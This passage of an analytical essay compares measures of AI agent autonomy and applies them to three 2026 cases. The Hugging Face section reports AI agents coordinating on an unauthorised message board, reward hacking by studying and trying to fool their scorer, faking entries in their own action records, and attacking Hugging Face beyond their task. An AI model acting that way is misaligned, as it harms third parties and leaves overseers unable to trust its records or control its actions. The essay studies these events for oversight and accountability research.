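This is the information that the agent's present state provides about its next one, beyond what the last m + 1 states of the environment provide. The measure suits an agent that can't influence its environment. For an agent in full control of its environment, they leave the environment out and use A* = I(S<sub>n+1</sub>; S<sub>n</sub>). The regression and information approaches are closely related. Barnett, Barrett and Seth, in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, showed that Granger causality is equivalent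 to its information-theoretic counterpart when the data are normally distributed.

Suppose the pricing agent regularly writes "Cut or hold?" to the stock agent and follows the answer. It starts 58 such exchanges in a month without any prompting, so its social autonomy is 0.98. But the latest answer is enough to predict the next price move, without any knowledge of the pricing agent's past, so A<sub>0</sub> is zero. Seth's measure is zero too. If the agent makes a random slip once in 20 moves, both regression models have the same errors, so the log of their ratio is ln 1 = 0. The social score is high because it counts the messages the agent sends, even though the agent sends them only to be told what to do. Self-determination depends on how the agent responds to what it receives.

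The result holds only if the record includes the messages. Suppose the stock agent repeats its previous answer nine times out of ten, with cuts and holds equally common overall. The pricing agent's last move then predicts its next one with 90 percent accuracy, and A* calculated from the price history alone is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. An analyst without the messages would mistake the stock agent's consistency for the pricing agent's self-determination.

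An agent can also score zero without being obedient. The agent in the earlier test that weighed each message and worked out the most profitable price would score zero if it worked everything out afresh each time, because the facts would predict its decision and knowing its past would add nothing. A program that alternates between two prices regardless of what anyone writes scores a full bit. These measures detect whether something inside an agent carries over from one step to the next, which might be a considered plan or a simple timer. They can't replace the test of varying a message and seeing which changes the agent responds to.

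In experiments with small artificial agents, the scores depended heavily on the task. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, trained agents to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols that was sometimes hidden. When the pattern was visible at least half the time, A<sub>0</sub> was only a small part of the information that determined the agents' next state. When it was mostly hidden, the agents had to rely on memory, and A<sub>0</sub> became the largest part. In a second task, an agent collected food on a grid, and its autonomy scores fell as it approached the best strategy, which left it fewer choices. A shop's best pricing agent might therefore score lower than a mediocre one.

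Memory is also a problem for the theory. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, evolved tiny neural networks that had to follow a path marked with turn signs. Networks that had to remember what the signs meant had about 1 bit of autonomy by a version of the Bertschinger measure, and those that didn't had about none. The remembered bit had probably come from the environment, so including more of the environment's history in the calculation might reduce the score to zero. With a long enough history, the measure may pick up only random noise. If we gave the analyst every message the pricing agent had ever received, almost nothing the agent knew would count as its own. Albantakis argues against discounting memory entirely, since it frees a system from whatever its environment is doing at that moment.

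When influence runs both ways, as it does among the shop's agents, records alone may not show who caused what. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a causal version of their measure for systems whose interactions are known. This version still can't attribute the next step to either the agent or the environment when only the two together determine it, as the inputs do in the two-bit game.

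### Reading the software

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) read the program that connects an agent's model to its tools, without running it, and rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy. They don't use message counts or behavioural records. The first two attributes concern impact (what the system can do), and the other three concern oversight. The last column of the table assumes that the shop's agents run in a container (a sealed-off software environment) and can use only ready-made tools for prices, orders, adverts and replies.

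| Attribute | Lower | Higher | The shop's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | Middle |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and to the machine it runs on | Middle |
| Orchestration of exchanges between agents | Fixed in advance | No limit | Higher |
| Human in the loop | Consults a person at every step | Never consults anyone | Higher |
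| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | Middle, because logs exist |

Many of these ratings come from a single setting in the code. In AutoGen, the open-source framework that Cihon and colleagues studied, each agent's human input setting can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen. They put seven at the highest level for never consulting a user and three at the highest level for unlimited exchanges. The raters' agreement was 0.64 overall, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools.

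This method is inexpensive, and the agent can't do damage during the test. It is also the only one here that directly measures agents' permission to communicate, though only coarsely, since limits of two and 10,000 rounds of conversation both count as middle. A person "in the loop" may also be talking to only one agent while a dozen others work behind it without human input.

Cihon and colleagues did not score how agents interact, what goals they pursue or what happens when something fails, because much of this depends on the model or appears only at run time. Two pricing agents can run on identical software and get identical ratings even if one weighs the messages it receives and the other obeys them. The shop also gets a middle rating for having logs, though its owner has never opened them. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied would have rated very high for what they could do,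 but they mostly waited for instructions.

### A theorem about responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga designed their profile to find out when it is possible to divide responsibility for an outcome among the individual people and AI agents involved. They set four conditions for a legitimate division:

- *Attributability.* Only those who had a causal effect on the outcome bear responsibility.
- *Foreseeability.* Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
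- *Non-vacuity.* At least one party's share reaches a minimum level.
- *Completeness.* The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops of influence that contain at least one person and one AI agent, for example when an agent proposes a price, the owner comments and the agent adjusts it. For each AI agent in such a loop, multiply the epistemic score by the executive score, and let Λ be the lowest product. If the smallest loop of this kind has N members, no division can meet all four conditions when

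Λ > 1 − 1/N.

According to the proof, each member can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability of at most 1 − Λ, so the N shares of responsibility can add up to no more than N(1 − Λ). If three members have a Λ of 0.7, each can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 0.9, and nobody bears the remaining tenth. Some responsibility is left over whenever Λ exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

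This relies on three assumptions. Each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what the human would do and what the agent does by itself. A party has some foresight of an outcome if and only if it affects that outcome. Every loop settles into a single stable state, which excludes cases such as two agents that keep overreacting to each other's prices.

One step in the proof looks doubtful even if we grant all three. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that members know little about one another's reasoning and must therefore assign the outcome a low probability. But if the umbrellas are nearly always discounted in July, an owner who knows nothing about the agents' reasoning can still predict the discount with 95 percent confidence. An intermediate formula in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's initial probability, but the final bound omits it. Unless that gap can be closed, the theorem seems to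 hold at most for outcomes that were unlikely from the start.

The theorem does not use the social score, so the pricing agent with 58 messages has a product of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 whether or not it may write to anyone. Free communication matters only through the loops it creates. A new channel between the owner and one agent could turn a loop of four into a loop of two, which lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5.

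Requiring a mixed loop also excludes groups with no person in them. In the hospital example, an AI model that allocates resources has the highest executive score, 0.8, but it is excluded from the calculation because it exchanges influence only with another AI model. The shop's four agents influence one another all month while the owner neither hears from them nor replies. The theorem therefore does not cover agents that talk freely without human oversight.

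Tibebu and Shemtaga say that systems without mixed loops remain governable at any level of autonomy. Their argument concerns one-way arrangements, such as officials reviewing AI-written drafts, and doesn't apply to four agents in a loop of their own. By the theorem's reasoning, nobody outside a loop has a causal effect on an outcome that arises entirely within it. Under attributability, the owner could then bear no share of the responsibility. It would fall only on the agents, which can't compensate a defrauded customer.

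An analyst could apply the theorem to the shop by drawing the shop's boundary differently. If customers count as members, they form a loop of two with the customer agent, because they write to it and react to its answers. Over a year, the owner might create another loop by reading each month's accounts and changing the instructions. The result depends on whom the analyst includes and over what period.

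Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem only on synthetic systems. In their main experiment, they randomly generated 3,000 systems, each with five people and five AI agents, and found unallocated responsibility exactly where the theorem predicts. This match was almost inevitable because their program calculated unallocated responsibility from the theorem's own formula. They accept that the result confirms the model's internal consistency, not its fit to real deployments.

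Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that extra transparency or auditing can't solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. But an owner who starts reading the agents' messages comes to share more of their beliefs, which lowers the epistemic score and may bring the system back under the threshold. The impossibility result also fails, as they acknowledge, if the group as a whole can bear responsibility. Courts already hold several defendants jointly liable for harm that can't be divided among them.

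### Data and totals

| Measure | Data it needs | Difficulty in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic score | Predictions by the agent and the human about the same events | The owner made no predictions |
| Executive score | Past approvals and refusals, or a model of the human's choices | The owner approved and refused nothing |
| Evaluative score | Choices that reveal what each party values | The same choice can serve several goals |
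| Social score | A message log that shows who started each exchange | Replies fit neither category |
| Seth's G-autonomy | A long numerical record of the agent's actions and of everything that might influence them | Messages are text |
| Bertschinger and colleagues' A<sub>m</sub> | Many repeated states of the agent and its environment | A language-model agent's state hardly ever repeats |
| Code inspection | The software and its settings | The ratings don't reflect behaviour |
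| Accountability theorem | A map of who influences whom, with epistemic and executive scores | No loop includes the owner |

The first two scores compare an agent with a human who is paying attention, so they are hardest to calculate for agents that nobody oversees. The social score requires only a log, so an insurer in a hurry would probably have little besides that score, although it is the weakest measure of whether an agent decides for itself.

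Applying the self-determination measures to a language-model agent requires drastically simplifying its memory. Ingel and colleagues estimated theirs from 600 time steps after reducing the agent's memory to 15 possible values. The shop's pricing agent may have thousands of words in its working memory. An analyst would have to reduce these to something like "cut" or "hold", and the result could depend on which categories the analyst chose.

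Small errors in the scores matter when a system is near a threshold. If the epistemic and executive scores may each be off by 0.05, Tibebu and Shemtaga allow for an error of 0.1 in the product. In their example, a financial trading system has a product of 0.621, just below its threshold of 0.667. With the safety margin they recommend, the system would be treated as above the threshold.

A single total is most misleading when its parts can rise for unrelated reasons. With equal weights, the pricing agent that sends 58 messages scores 0.40. A second agent sends no messages, shares the owner's values and has an epistemic score of 0.5, but half of its actions are ones the owner would not approve. It scores 0.25. If the epistemic and executive scores each get a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.1 each, the order reverses, with the first agent scoring 0.34 and the second 0.40. An insurer who saw only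 the equal-weight totals would charge more for the first agent, even though the second acts against its owner's wishes half the time.

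## Three real cases judged step by step

It is safer to answer five questions about a group of agents separately than to combine the answers into a single total, which can mislead. In which sense does someone call the agents autonomous? What oversight do they have? Whose goals do they pursue? What effect do their messages have? Should we judge each agent or the group? This section applies these questions to three cases from 2026.

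### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each task in the test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to write to one another on an improvised message board. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

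*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI with access to over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI did not pay them, but it chose which dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information.

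The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face blamed "an autonomous AI agent" five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The phrase most naturally means that a program had carried out an attack without a person directing each step. Hugging Face could hardly have meant that the agent had escaped its owner's authority or chosen its own goals, because it did not yet know whose agent it was. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, later wrote of the "first autonomous agent cyber attack". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". All three statements are about independence from human direction, so that is the sense to test first.

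OpenAI kept the right to stop the agents throughout and had several reasons to do so. According to its technical report on the incident, an internal team saw in late May that an agent was using an earlier message board and that agents were accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using such a board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the board. The tests resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents understood what the agents' messages meant, and agents had a new board the next day.

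OpenAI's monitoring next picked up suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The June alert is the more instructive failure. An inspector who checked only whether OpenAI had monitoring and an off switch would have found both. Staff had noticed the behaviour, traced it to the right evaluation and could have ended the run, but they did not recognise that it was time to act.

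The agents did not make up for the missing supervision. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did so. Some agents took their doubts to the board instead. One considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access but wondered whether this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). It asked the other agents to consent or veto, and dropped the idea when one vetoed it. The veto was real oversight of one decision, but it came from an agent that was probably part of the same attack.

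Reading the records would not have been a complete safeguard either. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain faked entries. The faked entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive the program scoring them and seldom reasoned about hiding anything from people, but the records would still have misled a person who relied on them.

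The tests were also unusual. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products have, and the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that it never meant to release. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how closely people supervise the agents that customers use.

### What the attacking agents were after

In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read in August, agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. A few also hesitated on ethical grounds, but these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. The transcripts contradict the first part of Fortune's July account (2026), which said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task.

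Many tasks really were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its programs cannot be broken into through the flaw the agent has to use. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Within hours, agents there had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

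The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that project. An AI model sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
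| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly aimed to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. Both accounts fit the table, since most agents had both reasons. The same model judged that about 60 percent of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 percent in solutions or other agents' records. These labels deserve some caution because the model that produced them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5 percent of the agents, and Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They did not have time to check the labels in detail.

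On either reading, the agents were trying to get a pass on a test from OpenAI. That is reward hacking, and it doesn't require a goal of their own. Agents that lowered their own chances of passing in order to help others are better evidence of such a goal. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their run, because the other agents could learn from the result how the test worked. One agent with a large remaining budget worried about giving up its chance, was urged to go ahead, and concluded that the sacrifice was "rational".

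This is partial evidence of an independent goal, because helping strangers with their tasks was not part of the volunteers' own tasks and was to the detriment of them. But many of the volunteers believed they had already failed, because they had seen their flag in a way that would count against them in scoring, so they had little left to lose. Another agent prepared a similar experiment but deleted it minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

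Even the agents that gave up something real were serving goals that OpenAI had set for other agents. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the patterns that contributed to the incident. It also believes the habit of unauthorised communication spread from training in which it had allowed agents to work together. An agent that helps its peers in the wrong setting may therefore be showing goal misgeneralisation rather than a considered change of aim. Wijk and colleagues could not check whether the same model would still put other agents first on an unrelated task, because OpenAI had deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it.

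### Influence and the agents that stayed out

These agents communicated on an enormous scale without permission. In other settings OpenAI gives agents a tool for messaging one another about a shared task, but it had not given these agents that tool. Anyone who read only the settings would have concluded that the 1,200 agents were isolated. They talked freely in the sense that no person limited what they wrote or to whom, but communicating at all went against their overseers' instructions. Agents can't disobey in this way in a shop whose owner allows all messages.

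Agents used most of the messages that were not files to share information and ideas, which in Barber and Martin's terms change beliefs. They used others to assign work. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had at some point received work that could be traced back to this coordinator.

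Agents also developed conventions for telling each other to hold, stop or go ahead, but other agents only sometimes obeyed. OpenAI quotes an agent that decided to respect another's hold and wait for permission, and a complaint that others had ignored requests to pause. In one team, a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it stopped answering. A teammate with a copy considered whether breaking the rule that only one agent could write the file was worse than leaving the file missing. It looked at how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The agent gave the rule a lot of weight but still made the decision itself.

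Other agents faced heavier pressure. One had promised to run an experiment that might ruin its chances, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing to lose and could "save hundreds". The reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against the experiment's value to the others and appears to have gone ahead. In OpenAI's example, an agent paused because it thought an action on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI treats this as a sign that agents did not reliably distrust goals from other agents. With a working second filter, in Castelfranchi's sense, the paused agent would have asked how following the order would help with its own task.

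About 500 agents on the board did not attack Hugging Face, but most of them probably never faced the choice, so they are weak evidence that each agent made up its own mind. When the attack began, 533 active agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90 percent of them quickly joined the attack, so at most 53 of the 500 came from this group. Agents that discovered the board during the attack also joined very quickly. Most of the 500 had therefore probably stopped running before the attack began, or arrived when it was nearly over.

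Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused outright. It decided that the others were doing something malicious and that it should keep away. A second agent avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. The refusal shows that reading the board did not force an agent to attack, but since two runs of the same model can differ by chance, we can't tell from it how many of the 700 were equally able to refuse.

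Many agents might also have taken the same opportunity without encouragement, since about 95 percent of them ran on the same prototype and most had the same kind of impossible task. Near-unanimous participation therefore doesn't prove that they were obeying orders. The timing does suggest that messages mattered, because on 11 July the share of agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent once news of a first successful break-in was on the board. But only 25 of the 100 joiners in the table had reasons that included an assignment or a place in a division of labour. Most seem to have learned of an opportunity and taken it, which left more of the decision to them than an order would have.

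### One attacker or 700

For the attack itself, the group is the better unit to judge. Agents specialised, passed on stolen credentials and built on one another's discoveries. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. The projects also lasted longer than the agents working on them. The agent that founded the board handed its notes to a newcomer it met, which had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became the coordinator that gave out a tenth of the assignments, so stopping the founder at that point would have changed little.

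The agents were far from perfectly coordinated. They duplicated work, overwrote each other's files and accidentally impersonated one another, until some began signing messages cryptographically. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the attack faded. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended these runs, but they do not know which. Because the coordinators stopped along with so many other agents, we can't tell whether the attack faded for lack of coordinators or simply for lack of agents.

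Overall, the agents on the board were autonomous from OpenAI in how they went about passing the test, including by means that OpenAI had ruled out. OpenAI still had authority over them but used it poorly, and nothing so far shows that the agents had an aim of their own. Individual agents had less freedom than the group, though more than their near-unanimity suggests. This verdict is weakest on how much the agents influenced one another, because the investigators studied only agents that had used the board and had no comparison with agents that faced the same impossible tasks but never received a message.

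### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in early 2026. Agents post, comment on each other's posts and vote on them. The platform exists to let them communicate, so the puzzle is the reverse of the one at OpenAI. The accounts visibly communicate, but it is unclear how much of the communication is the agents' own.

The relevant sense of "autonomous" is therefore modest. To call a Moltbook agent autonomous about its posts, we need to know that it decided what to write, even if a person set its general aim. Suppose an agent publishes a manifesto demanding that agents keep their conversations secret from humans. The post would look the same in each of three cases. The user might have dictated every word. The user might have asked for something provocative and left the rest to the agent, which would then have had executive autonomy about the text. Or the agent might have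 read a discussion and written the manifesto without being asked.

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tries to separate human influence from behaviour that emerges among the agents. Lee and colleagues, who cite that work, still find it hard to tell from public traces alone how far the agents' own decisions drive what they do, because users may prompt the agents directly and other outside steering is possible. They therefore regard Moltbook as strong evidence of large-scale interaction but only limited evidence of autonomy.

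In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action behind 93 and traced six more to an agent or its software. They could then read the agent's reasoning. Outsiders who study Moltbook can read the posts, but not the agents' transcripts or the users' instructions.

The same gap makes oversight hard to judge. An account may be equally active whether its user reads every draft before it appears or has forgotten that the agent exists. Shapira and colleagues' agents mostly acted when people prompted them, but those researchers were deliberately working with the agents, and ordinary users may pay much less attention.

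The agents' goals are also hard to establish. Lee and colleagues point out that agents may act for different users, but that the agents' prompts and incentives are not transparent enough to show whether they have stable objectives of their own. An agent that promotes a product for a week might be following an instruction, copying a popular kind of post or pursuing a goal it chose earlier.

Visible replies also aren't enough to establish whether one agent's messages influenced another. If one agent posts an argument and another announces that it has changed its mind, the first may have persuaded it, or the second agent's user may have told it to agree. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the messages, but only if they also controlled what the user wrote.

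For Moltbook, it makes sense to start with each agent and its user as the unit, because the agents may serve unconnected people. The agents on OpenAI's board, by contrast, had the same kind of task and worked on common projects. A trend that spreads across Moltbook might be a group effect among agents, or thousands of users might have seen the same joke and passed it on.

Moltbook's public record does not justify calling its agents autonomous, though some of them may well be. The weakest point of this verdict is that it relies on posts alone, since outsiders have nothing else. Private logs and user instructions from a sample of accounts could overturn it by showing either that those agents are autonomous or that they are not.

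### Anthropic's research agents

Anthropic, which develops Claude, runs about 30,000 agents at a time on an internal research platform, 25 times the number of agents that used OpenAI's message board. According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision.

"Leads" comes closest to executive autonomy. If Claude leads research, it presumably chooses many of the steps while people supervise the work. The 26 percent is a share of work, not of agents, and it doesn't measure how autonomous Claude is. A few agents could account for most of the work that Claude leads, while thousands of others run small jobs that people specified in detail.

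These agents differ from the shop's because humans supervise them, but "human supervision" can mean many things. If 1,000 people supervised 30,000 agents, each would be responsible for 30. They could probably review the results of most projects, but not every step. Whether this is enough depends partly on how quickly a supervisor would notice an agent going outside its task, though the OpenAI case shows that noticing may not be enough.

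The overall aims come from Anthropic, and leading a project does not change that, however many subgoals an agent sets along the way.

Neither the number of agents nor the index measures communication between them. The index could be 26 percent whether the 30,000 agents are isolated workers that each report to a person or teams that plan together and review each other's results. Isolated agents should be judged one project at a time. If teams of agents agree on plans among themselves and a person sees only the final proposal, it is better to judge the team as a whole, and supervisors need access to its discussions. A rule against messages would not be enough to show that agents are isolated, because OpenAI intended its agents to be isolated too.

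On these figures, Claude has considerable autonomy in choosing how to do part of Anthropic's research, while the company keeps authority over all of it. The figures do not support calling the agents independent of human oversight. The main weakness of this evidence is that Anthropic measured itself and used its own models to make the ratings, so its claims about both "leads" and "supervision" need an outside check.

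### The cases side by side

None of the three real cases is known to involve agents that both talk freely to one another and act without human oversight. OpenAI's agents talked at length but without permission, and the company could have stopped them. Moltbook's agents have permission to talk, but outsiders can't tell how closely their users direct them. Anthropic's agents work under supervision, and how much they talk is unknown. Both conditions hold only in the shop example, where they are stipulated.

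| Question | OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack | Moltbook | Anthropic's research agents | The shop example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sense of "autonomous"? | No human directed the steps | The agent decides what to post | Claude leads part of the work | The agents choose the means to profit |
| What oversight? | Monitoring and authority to stop, used too late | Varies by user and is hard to see | Human supervision of unknown closeness | No review, but an off switch |
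| Whose goals? | OpenAI's tests, pursued by cheating and partly on other agents' behalf | Unclear | Anthropic's | The owner's |
| What did messages do? | No permission, very heavy use; spread opportunities and some orders | Full permission, visible use, uncertain influence | Not measured by either figure | Full permission; influence needs testing |
| Which unit? | The group for the attack, each agent for a refusal | Each agent with its user | Each project, or the team if agents plan together | Depends on the decision |
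| Verdict | Autonomous as a group about means, not shown to be so about aims | Not established | Autonomous about some means, under supervision | Autonomous about means, not about the aim |
| Weakest point | No comparison with agents that received no messages | Outsiders see only the posts | Anthropic rated itself with its own models | The case is invented |
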